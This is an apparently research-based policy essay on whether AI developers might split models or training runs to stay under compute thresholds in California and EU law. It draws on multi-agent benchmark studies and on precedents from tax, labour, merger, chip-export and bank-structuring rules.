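A developer can combine several specialist models into one after training them. Averaging their parameters usually works only if they started as copies of the same base model, because networks trained separately from scratch organise what they learn in different ways. The developer can also train a new model using all the specialists as teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a reinforcement learning experiment in which a program taught by several task-specific experts matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and eventually performed 42.2% better. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note by Harned, also describes methods that splice parts of different language models into one that outperforms the originals.

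These results suggest that merging can preserve much of the specialists' capability, but they do not show how close four merged specialists would come to a large model with the same total compute. Under EU rules, specialists that have been merged also no longer count as separate models.

Many developers already use mixture-of-experts models, which contain experts and a router. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with doubling efficiency. But the experts in such a model learn together in one training run, so the gain is weak evidence of how well four separately trained models would perform.

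A router between separate models adds no knowledge, so the answer to a request sent to the biology specialist depends on how good that specialist is at biology. A scaling law for general text cannot determine this. Suppose biology makes up half of the specialist's 20 trillion training tokens and a tenth of the large model's 40 trillion. The specialist then trains on 10 trillion tokens of biology and the large model on 4 trillion. The large model has twice as many parameters and learns from related fields, but the specialist could come close to it or surpass it in biology if enough useful biology text exists. The specialist would be at a greater disadvantage on a problem that required both advanced biology and difficult programming.

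The router can also combine answers. Harned describes a "mixture of agents", in which models see one another's answers before giving their own. Six openly available models working this way beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test designed to approximate people's preferences between chatbot answers. Harned points out that each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4o very likely was too, because Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above that level at the end of 2024. The result shows that a group of models can beat a strong model on such a test, but not that a group can replace a model trained above the threshold.

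### More computation for each request

A developer can also make up for less training by using more compute when the model answers. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers from which another program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and programming, they think increasing compute per request by five to six orders of magnitude can substitute for three to four orders of magnitude more training compute. Beyond these limits, ability levels off.

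The estimates come from a 2023 analysis that Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson for the research group Epoch AI. Pistillo and Villalobos support them with two examples. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a programming benchmark, a thousandfold increase in computation per request helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* similarly suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at the time of use, but it includes no measurement of its own.

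If the same trade-off holds for smaller steps, one of the four specialists would need 4 to 8 times its usual computation per request to match the large model. Because it has half as many parameters, it uses about half as much computation per token, so the total would be 2 to 4 times what the large model uses. One of 25 models would need 25 to 125 times its usual computation, or 5 to 25 times what the large model uses.

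Repeated attempts help most when something can identify the right answer, as software tests can in programming. The developer of the large model can use this method too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested models from three families with different limits on thinking tokens. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 increased a single model's average accuracy from 29% to 39%. Longer reasoning therefore weakens the link between training compute and ability, whether or not a developer splits its models.

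### Teams of models against a single model

A router can divide a task among several specialists or have them discuss it, instead of choosing just one. Such teams often do better than a single model that answers once, but they also use more computation. A fair comparison therefore lets the single model reason for longer, or give several answers and use the most common one.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reexamined nine studies. In 318 comparisons that tested teams against both a single answer and repeated answers from one model, teams beat the single answer 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The sample is not representative of the field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

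*PACE* also reports a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, compared with 58.1% for a vote among independent answers using similar compute, a difference within the margin of error. The debaters all agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers did so on 2.4%. A mixture of agents did clearly worse than voting, by 7.2 points. Mixing Llama with another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made their errors less alike but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

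*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on the same test. At comparable compute, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and a mixture of agents beat voting by 2.7. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. The gains are also small, and they were read from a chart of cost against accuracy, without matching compute on each question.

Tran and Kiela matched the number of thinking tokens more strictly and compared one model with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every token limit except the lowest, 100. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, against 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a team that worked through the steps in order. Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, which holds that messages derived from some information cannot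 contain more about the answer than the original information does. A team can still do better if a single model handles a long or confusing text badly.

Other tasks suit teams better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, team designs and tasks, giving teams and single models the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single model at financial analysis, where the work divides into separate parts. Teams without a coordinator did 9.2% better at web browsing. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every team design did worse, by between 39% and 70%. Extra models also tended to reduce performance once a single model could solve more than 45% of a task. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only about 37% of the variation, so the patterns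 are rough guides.

More compute does not necessarily make a team of models better than a single model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much compute only tied with a single model, at 73.9% each. Dividing a task worked much better in *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. The system splits the work into smaller goals among a team. Giving one team more compute remained better than starting a second team until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For a version that worked sequentially, that point came at about 22 calls. The team may have kept benefiting from more compute because a computer can check proofs.

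Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of divided information most closely resembles a group of specialists who each know something the others do not. Five copies of Llama had to choose among four candidates, and each saw only part of the evidence. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, below the 25% expected from guessing, while a single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Most copies began with the same wrong candidate and seldom switched, and all five mentioned all the evidence unique to them in only 6% of cases. The model was small, and stronger ones may share information better.

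### What the four specialists would keep

None of these experiments compares several smaller models with one large model at the same total training compute. They mostly compare a model with itself and vary how it is used. Each of the four specialists would also start with less training than the single large model, and discussion among them is unlikely to make up for that on most tasks.

The developer can reduce the disadvantage by building the specialists on a shared base. With the smaller base described in the last section, each specialist has a total of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training and still falls outside the American laws. Its reducible loss is 15–17% above the large model's, instead of 24–28%, and the delay falls from 18 months to about 12. These estimates assume that specialised training is equally useful for everything, so the specialists would probably be somewhat weaker in general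 and stronger in their own fields than estimated.

Pistillo and Villalobos's exchange rate implies that such a specialist could make up the remaining gap at about 1.6 to 2.4 times the large model's cost per request. The programming specialist has the best chance, because tests can check its work. The biology specialist might match the large model on biology questions. The group would do worst on long projects that combine several fields, where each step depends on the last and the models have to pass what they know to one another.

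The developer would lose far more capability if it used the same budget to avoid the European threshold. It would need about 25 separately trained models, each with 65–77% more reducible loss than the large model and about three and a half years behind it. A shared base would not help if the Commission treated all the copies as one model. But a developer with a tenth of the budget could train four specialists from scratch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, and would lose no larger a share of its capability than the developer in California.

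## Whether developers would split on purpose

Splitting pays for a developer if the legal burden it avoids is worth more than what it gives up:

compliance cost avoided + value of delay avoided > revenue lost + extra running cost + expected penalty

Delay matters if a law makes the developer wait before it can release a model. Revenue falls if customers notice that the specialists are weaker. The developer can make up for some of that weakness by using more computation for each request, so it will choose the mix of lost revenue and higher running costs that costs least in total. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is close to zero where the split is lawful, as it is for the four specialists in California.

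### A leading laboratory and two smaller developers

Compliance cost is the hardest term to estimate. A 2021 study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models then, and a frontier developer that has to test for dangerous capabilities and secure its models will spend far more. The compliance costs and revenues in the table are therefore assumptions. Training costs follow Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

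| | Leading laboratory | Follower | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold to avoid | 10^26 (California) | 10^26 (California) | 10^25 (EU) |
| Planned training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Training cost | $168 million | $84 million | $17 million |
| Assumed annual revenue | $10 billion | $600 million | $50 million |
| Assumed annual compliance cost | $50 million | $10 million | $5 million |
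| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 1.7% | 10% |

The last row gives the largest share of revenue that each developer could lose before avoidance stopped saving money, if nothing else changed. For the leading laboratory, that share is 0.5%. Building four specialist models would put it 12 to 18 months behind a competitor that spent the same budget on one model, and it would probably lose far more than 0.5% of its customers. If it lost 10%, splitting would cost $1 billion to save $50 million. It could try to close the gap with extra computation, but that would multiply the cost per request by 1.6 to 2.4, adding at least $1.8 billion a year for a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on serving customers. Delay barely matters, because the EU and California require documents and notices but do not make developers wait for permission to release a model.

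The follower would do better to train a single model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP than to split. By the scaling laws in the last section, that model would have only about 3% more reducible loss than the one it planned and would be two or three months behind it. It would also cost about $15 million less to train. Two models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would have 11–13% more reducible loss and would need a router. With so little capability at stake, the compliance cost is reason enough to stay below the threshold, but the follower would do so with one slightly smaller model, so an aggregation rule would not affect it.

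The start-up has the strongest reason to split. Training at the European threshold costs so little that compliance could add almost a third to the start-up's training bill. The start-up could lose up to a tenth of its revenue and still gain by training four specialists with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. A start-up that sells a programming assistant might lose much less.

### Tax and labour thresholds

Economists have studied how companies behave near a threshold by counting how many are on each side. If a rule has no effect, the number of companies should change smoothly with size. An unexpectedly large number of companies just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, suggests that companies are avoiding it.

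In Britain, companies must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 to £81,000 between 2004 and 2014. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues examined 3.46 million annual records from almost a million companies. They grouped the companies into £1,000 bands of turnover, fitted a smooth curve to the counts in bands away from the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual counts. The surplus of companies just below the threshold was 1.36 times the number in an ordinary band (standard error 0.20).

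Yet 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Registration can be worthwhile because it lets companies reclaim the VAT they pay on supplies and lets their business customers reclaim the VAT they are charged. Among companies unlikely to volunteer, bunching was almost three times as strong in the industries that sell most to consumers as in those that sell least. Similarly, an AI developer whose business customers ask for safety documents might have less to gain from avoiding a law that requires them. However, Liu and colleagues left out companies in larger VAT groups, so their figures mainly reflect businesses staying small or reporting less, and provide little evidence about businesses that divided themselves.

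France imposes many duties on companies with 50 or more employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax data from 1995 to 2007 and found a large surplus of companies with 49 employees. Their model contains a version of the inequality above, in which a manager compares the profit from stopping at 49 with the profit from growing to the best size and paying for the duties. They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that companies that would otherwise have had 50 to about 58 employees stayed at 49. Those that would have been largest gave up about a sixth of their size, and the follower in the table gives up about the same share of its training compute.

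Garicano and colleagues also checked whether companies had split into subsidiaries. The drop at 50 appeared even among companies that belonged to no group, so splitting could not explain all of it. The drop became smaller when they added subsidiaries together, which could mean that some groups had divided themselves to avoid the rules.

Another explanation is that many of the companies with 49 employees really had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each company's headcount from its employees' payroll records, and the surplus at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among companies with 50, by two among companies with 51, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. Under-reporting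 also seems to have helped companies avoid setting up works councils, since the share with an active council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could matter much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors and workers are hard to hide. They found that their cost estimates held up with payroll data, although the jump at 50 was less clear there. Askenazy and colleagues make the stronger case about misreporting, because they reconstructed exactly the number companies had to declare. They explain that a false headcount on a tax return carried little risk, since it did not change the tax due and inspectors had no reason to check it.

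AI developers also measure their own compute. A developer slightly above a compute threshold may find it cheaper to choose a favourable estimate than to train one smaller model, let alone four. The EU allows a 30% margin of error in these estimates, which gives developers some room to do this without making a false statement.

The closest example of companies dividing themselves comes from Japan, which gave small businesses preferential treatment when it introduced VAT in 1989. In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji compared company sizes before and after the tax to see whether large companies had "masqueraded" as several small ones by incorporating parts of their business separately. Onji found that corporations had clustered just below the threshold. The practice was widespread and began quickly, but it accounted for only 3.4% of the revenue that the government lost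 through the preferential treatment. Many companies can split without undermining most of a rule's effect, at least when the threshold is meant to exempt many companies. AI laws, however, apply to so few developers that even one developer splitting could matter.

### Mergers too small to report

American companies must notify the government before they complete a large merger. An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum value for notification from at most $15 million to $50 million. The legal standard for blocking a merger stayed the same, so the change allows a fairly clean test of the effect of notification.

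Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers that the amendment had exempted with larger ones that still required notice, from 1994 to 2011. Within each group, the study also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to raise prices, with other mergers. Only mergers between competitors in the newly exempt group rose sharply, by an estimated 324 a year, whereas a general merger boom should have affected all four categories. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann's online appendix (2018) reports nearly the same result after leaving out deals above $150 million, and again after leaving out software companies.

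Companies attempted mergers that they would not have attempted under scrutiny, but these figures do not show that they reduced the value of their deals to escape notice. Wollmann did not look for bunching near the threshold, partly because companies like round numbers, and 293 deals had a value of exactly $50 million. The law also forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) looked for deals bunched just below the merger filing thresholds and found about 40% more than expected. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with national income and no longer falls on a round number, which makes bunching easier to see. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), the three researchers wrote that the contracts for such deals offer lower premiums and use payment formulas that leave more discretion over the price.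 The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* mentions a technology deal at 99.5% of the filing threshold.

Companies also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 mergers and found that about 60% had no published value. After 2001, the number of these deals grew by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published value. Authorities can still challenge a small merger if they hear about it, so the companies have a reason not to publicize it.

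Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher filing threshold led to more mergers but objects that nobody has shown they were harmful. Wollmann identified competitors by broad industry codes, and companies that share a code often do not compete. In 52 of 80 old cartel cases, the official industry was at least 100 times larger than the market the cartel affected. Some companies may have found small mergers cheaper once they no longer had to file. Stapp's objection about harm is fair, although Kepler and colleagues later found that prices and profit margins rose after deals just below the threshold.

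Wollmann's result suggests that AI thresholds could change behaviour even if nobody splits a model. Developers who know they don't have to report may release models they would have held back if the law covered them.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The best-documented example of designing around a threshold in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and 600, so it reached both limits.

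Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one number. Within about a month it was offering the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept the A100's processing performance. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, reducing the data exchange rate from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and selling the result as the H800. Chinese developers had to work around the slower connections, but they could still train large models on these chips.

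The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on data exchange. Any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Buyers could still have turned to many smaller chips, so the department added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

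The H100 has a performance score of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and all four would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten equal chips for each to score below 1,600.

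A density threshold works for chips because dividing a chip doesn't change its density. No comparable measure exists for a model's training compute. A specialist model trained with a quarter of the compute can't be distinguished by that figure from any other model of its size, whether it works alone or with three others.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lower tier of the new rules began at a performance of 2,400, or a density of 3.2 for less powerful chips, and the H20 fell just below both. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well.

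Nvidia had much more at stake than the developers in the table. Without a licence it could not sell to China at all, so it stood to lose the revenue from a whole market. It also gave up little in the A800, because slower connections reduced the chip's performance less than slower processing would have. The episode shows that an AI company will redesign a product within months to fit a published number when compliance is expensive and avoidance is not. Under current AI laws, compliance is mostly inexpensive for developers and avoidance is expensive.

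### Is there a cluster below the AI thresholds?

Research on compute structuring relies mainly on hypothetical cases. Neither Egan and Heim nor Pistillo and Villalobos document a real developer that sized or divided a model to escape an AI law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note only that such laws could make releasing a model above the threshold less attractive.

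Counts of large models could in principle reveal avoidance, as counts of British companies did. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Epoch AI counted 33 above 10^25. But these counts cover only models above the thresholds, so they can't show whether models cluster below them, as they would if developers were avoiding the rules.

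A rough calculation shows how hard such a cluster would be to find. In Kumar and Manning's model, fitted to releases from 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger receive between 8 and 12.6 times as much of the world's training compute. That implies similar numbers of models in each tenfold range. With 28 models between 10^25 and 10^26, we would expect a similar number between 10^24 and 10^25, about three of them between 8 × 10^24 and the threshold. Even if avoidance doubled that to six, a count at least that high would occur about one time in twelve without any avoidance.

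The data are also too imprecise for such a narrow band. When a developer discloses nothing about a model's size or hardware, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. That estimate could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The 2025 counts also come too early. The EU's duties began only that August and California had not yet passed SB 53, so developers had little reason to avoid either threshold when they planned those models.

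Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above the 10^26 threshold, and projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. If these forecasts are right, the thresholds are not deterring many developers from crossing them, though a few could be staying below unnoticed.

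### Gains from scale and heavier duties

The argument that developers are unlikely to split models on purpose rests on how they already use their compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that 90% of the training compute behind the models released in 2023 went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. Another 8.6% went into models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. The law gave developers no reason to prefer large models, so they evidently thought large models were a better use of the compute than many more small ones.

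Splitting becomes less attractive to the leading developers as their compute budgets grow. A developer with a budget of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 25 models to stay below California's threshold. It would lose as much capability as a developer with a tenth of that budget would lose by staying below the EU's threshold. Only a developer that wants somewhat more compute than the threshold allows can split it among a handful of models, and the leaders will not stay in that position for long.

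Developers may have more reason to split models in future, because legal duties that are now light could become heavier. Suppose a law required the leading laboratory to obtain approval before release, and approval took six months. If the new model would have earned an extra $2 billion a year, the delay would cost $1 billion, as much as the assumed loss from splitting. A longer wait, or a risk that the government would refuse approval, would make splitting the less expensive choice. But competitors would face the same delay, so the laboratory would lose fewer customers to them.

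Smaller developers might respond sooner. Each year, better methods make a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP more capable, so these developers have less need to cross the threshold. Stricter duties would give them another reason to stay below it.

Both sides can therefore be right about different companies. The leading laboratories are unlikely to split models under the laws now in force, but small developers near the European threshold might. A legislator who adds a licence or a waiting period cannot assume that developers will behave as they do today, because splitting would let them avoid a far greater burden than it does now.

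### Patchwork AGI

All of this assumes that a developer weighs the law before dividing a model. Tomašev and colleagues describe how capability could spread across many models without anyone considering the law. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they think it might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents. These agents are programs that use models to carry out tasks, and none would be generally intelligent alone.

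The argument starts from the uneven abilities of existing models, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Developers add tools and instructions that suit an agent to a particular field, often making it worse at others. This practice and the demand for cheaper models produce many specialized agents. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents find one another and exchange work. As connecting agents becomes cheaper, they form more connections, and the network can take on tasks that no single agent could complete.

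In one example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth run the calculations, then writes the summary itself. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single strong model with search, a document reader and the ability to run code could write the same report. The experiments in the last section also give reason to doubt that a group of weaker models can generally match a stronger one. The hypothesis depends on specialists having real advantages in their own fields, which is plausible but not yet established for general intelligence.

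If it is correct, the change might come gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing work among them. The change might not require a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on unplanned systems because a developer who deliberately builds a modular system can add safeguards while building it. That reasoning is weaker for a developer who chose a modular design to escape a safety law.

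If specialists cost less to run and satisfy customers, splitting a model into them would be profitable even if compliance were free. A purpose test, which applies only if avoiding the law was an aim, would not cover a split made only for those reasons. Suppose four unrelated companies each train a specialist because customers will pay for it, and a fifth runs the router. Their product could be identical to one that a single company had split to avoid SB 53. A purpose test would cover the single company's product, if a regulator could prove the motive, but not the product made by the five companies.

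A rule that added up the models of companies under common control would also miss the first product, because the five companies are independent. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring what groups of agents can do together, including the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete and the formation of stable clusters that exchange large amounts of data. Somebody would have to do this monitoring, though it would not require proof of anyone's intentions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that in a large network responsibility is hard to trace and central oversight may be impossible.

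## Banking law: punishing the purpose of splitting

American banking law deals with splitting in two ways. An aggregation rule requires banks to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day, whatever their purpose. A separate criminal law, which banks and prosecutors have worked with since 1987, punishes people who break up their cash to avoid a report. The counting rules in current AI laws do not depend on purpose, so an offence of this kind would be new to them.

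### The aggregation rule and the offence

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. Investigators use the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. Only the bank has this duty, although the Act allowed the Treasury to impose it on customers as well.

The Senate Banking Committee (2025) points out that the reporting thresholds have not changed since the system began, but they may soon. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that reached the full House in March 2026, would raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A Senate bill has the same figure, and *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in September that the Treasury was also considering an increase.

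Under the aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule's text in the eCFR's *Aggregation* still had the $10,000 figure as of August 2026. All of the bank's domestic branches count as a single bank. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, and counts a weekend deposit towards the next business day.

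The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or to help or attempt to do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The money does not have to come from crime. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual federal examiners use to inspect banks, quotes the official definition of structuring, which covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days".

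Suppose a customer has $13,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 first and $4,000 later. If both deposits reach the same bank on Monday and the bank knows they come from one person, it has to report $13,000, even if the customer split the cash by accident. If the second deposit comes on Tuesday or goes to a different bank, the deposits are not added together and no report is due. The customer has then committed an offence only if the aim was to prevent a report.

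Banking law needs both the aggregation rule and the offence. If it had only the aggregation rule, customers could avoid every report by waiting a day between deposits. Without that rule, prosecutors would have to prove the purpose behind every pair of deposits, including those that a bank can quickly add up.

### Ratzlaf and the knowledge of illegality

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of his debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when they heard that the bank would have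 to report the two purchases together. The aggregation rule worked within each bank, but the Ratzlafs avoided it by using several banks.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports, and the government did not claim that the money came from crime. He argued that he had not known structuring was illegal. The penalty section at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this word required the government to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

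Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the word would otherwise add nothing, because the offence already required a purpose of evading reports. She also rejected the government's claim that nobody structures cash innocently. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. An 1873 decision had accepted that a debtor could write two $10 cheques instead of one for $20 to escape a stamp duty. The four dissenters replied that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse and that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report must already know that the government regulates cash.

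The decision disrupted enforcement. *Structuring*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, explains that investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the offence. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and many people with earlier convictions petitioned the courts. In September 1994 Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. The government now has to prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks must report large cash transactions, and intended to evade the reporting requirement. It doesn't have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime.

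Under the amendment, Ginsburg's business owner could be a criminal, as the government had conceded she would be on its reading of the law. Her motive is to avoid an audit, but she splits the deposits for the purpose of preventing a report, and that purpose is enough. The same distinction would apply to an AI developer. A company that trains four small models to stay outside California's law has the forbidden purpose, even if its motive, avoiding expensive safety paperwork, is respectable. It would not have that purpose if it trained them because they are cheaper to run, even if it knew that the law wouldn't apply.

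### How investigators prove purpose

People who structure cash transactions rarely state their purpose, so investigators infer it from conduct. The majority in *Ratzlaf* accepted that a jury may also infer a defendant's knowledge from conduct. Cheques for $9,500 from a series of banks on the same trip, and two cancelled purchases, are hard to explain except as structuring.

Most cases are less clear. FFIEC tells banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, but to look at the customer's history and the nature of the transactions. Signs of structuring include money orders with consecutive numbers in groups that total less than $10,000, or the same handwriting on instruments from many places.

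Suspicious-activity reports give investigators information that ordinary cash reports miss. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, requires banks to have systems for identifying suspicious transactions and to report apparent structuring above certain amounts, which the Senate Banking Committee gives as $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances. A suspicious-activity report can therefore cover transactions of $9,000 on Monday and $4,000 on Tuesday, which the aggregation rule leaves out. The bank needs only a suspicion to file a report, and investigators and courts decide whether the customer had the forbidden purpose.

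### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a court action against the property itself that doesn't require criminal charges against the owner. Agents need probable cause to seize the money. To keep it, the government has to show that the money was more likely than not structured, which is a lower standard than a conviction requires.

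This was dangerous for businesses that handle a lot of cash. A gas station that takes in $4,500 a day and goes to the bank every other day will make a long series of $9,000 deposits. Its bank records may look the same as those of a drug dealer who has split a much larger sum.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power between fiscal years 2012 and 2015. Over that period, the IRS used civil forfeiture in 649 structuring investigations and seized assets worth $130.6 million. In 231 of the roughly 300 cases the auditors sampled, the money had a legal source. The government kept $17.1 million from those 231 cases, or about $74,000 a case. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) puts them at 83% of the investigations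 in the sample. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* gives a slightly higher count of 252 cases with legal money, of which 210 involved businesses such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify a seizure, and in most cases they interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that the agents had considered the explanations. Agents told people about their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in only five of 229 interviews. In 37 investigations the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement over the seized money.

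Richard Weber, the head of the IRS's criminal investigators, replied that the agency had never broken the law, because the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Weber was right about the Act. Some of these owners probably did intend to avoid reports, and a lawful source of money does not disprove that. But intention is an element of the offence, and agents who seized the money before asking about the reason treated the pattern of transactions as if it were the offence.

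The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, when it stopped pursuing forfeiture for structuring alone if the money was legal, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year, though it had been falling before. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 put a similar limit into law. Structuring legal money is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it comes from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. If the owner asks for a hearing, the agency must return the money unless a court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days.

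### Translating the system to AI

How the banking rules would apply to AI depends on what the developer splits. The table compares splitting a training run among cloud providers with putting separate models behind a router.

| Banking | One training run in pieces | Several models behind a router |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Developer | Developer |
| Bank | Cloud provider | Nobody; the developer reports on itself |
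| Cash transaction | Computing job | Finished model |
| Dollars | FLOP | FLOP |
| One business day | The months that training takes | The period in which the models come into joint use |
| Cash report | Notice of a large job | Notice of a model, and the safety duties that follow |

Of the ways to split a model, dividing one training run among cloud providers is the most like splitting bank transactions. A developer who divides a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers gives each a job of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of them can see the total, much as Ratzlaf spread his transactions across several banks. Current AI laws already count the whole run towards the finished model, so the developer gains nothing from the split unless it also hides the total. Rules for cloud providers would be a separate way to detect the split.

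FinCEN considered a similar question about partial knowledge, in which a customer gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. Under the wording of the aggregation rule, the company's knowledge should be enough for the payments to count as one $14,000 transaction. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that sells through several resellers could have to add up jobs that no single reseller would recognise as large.

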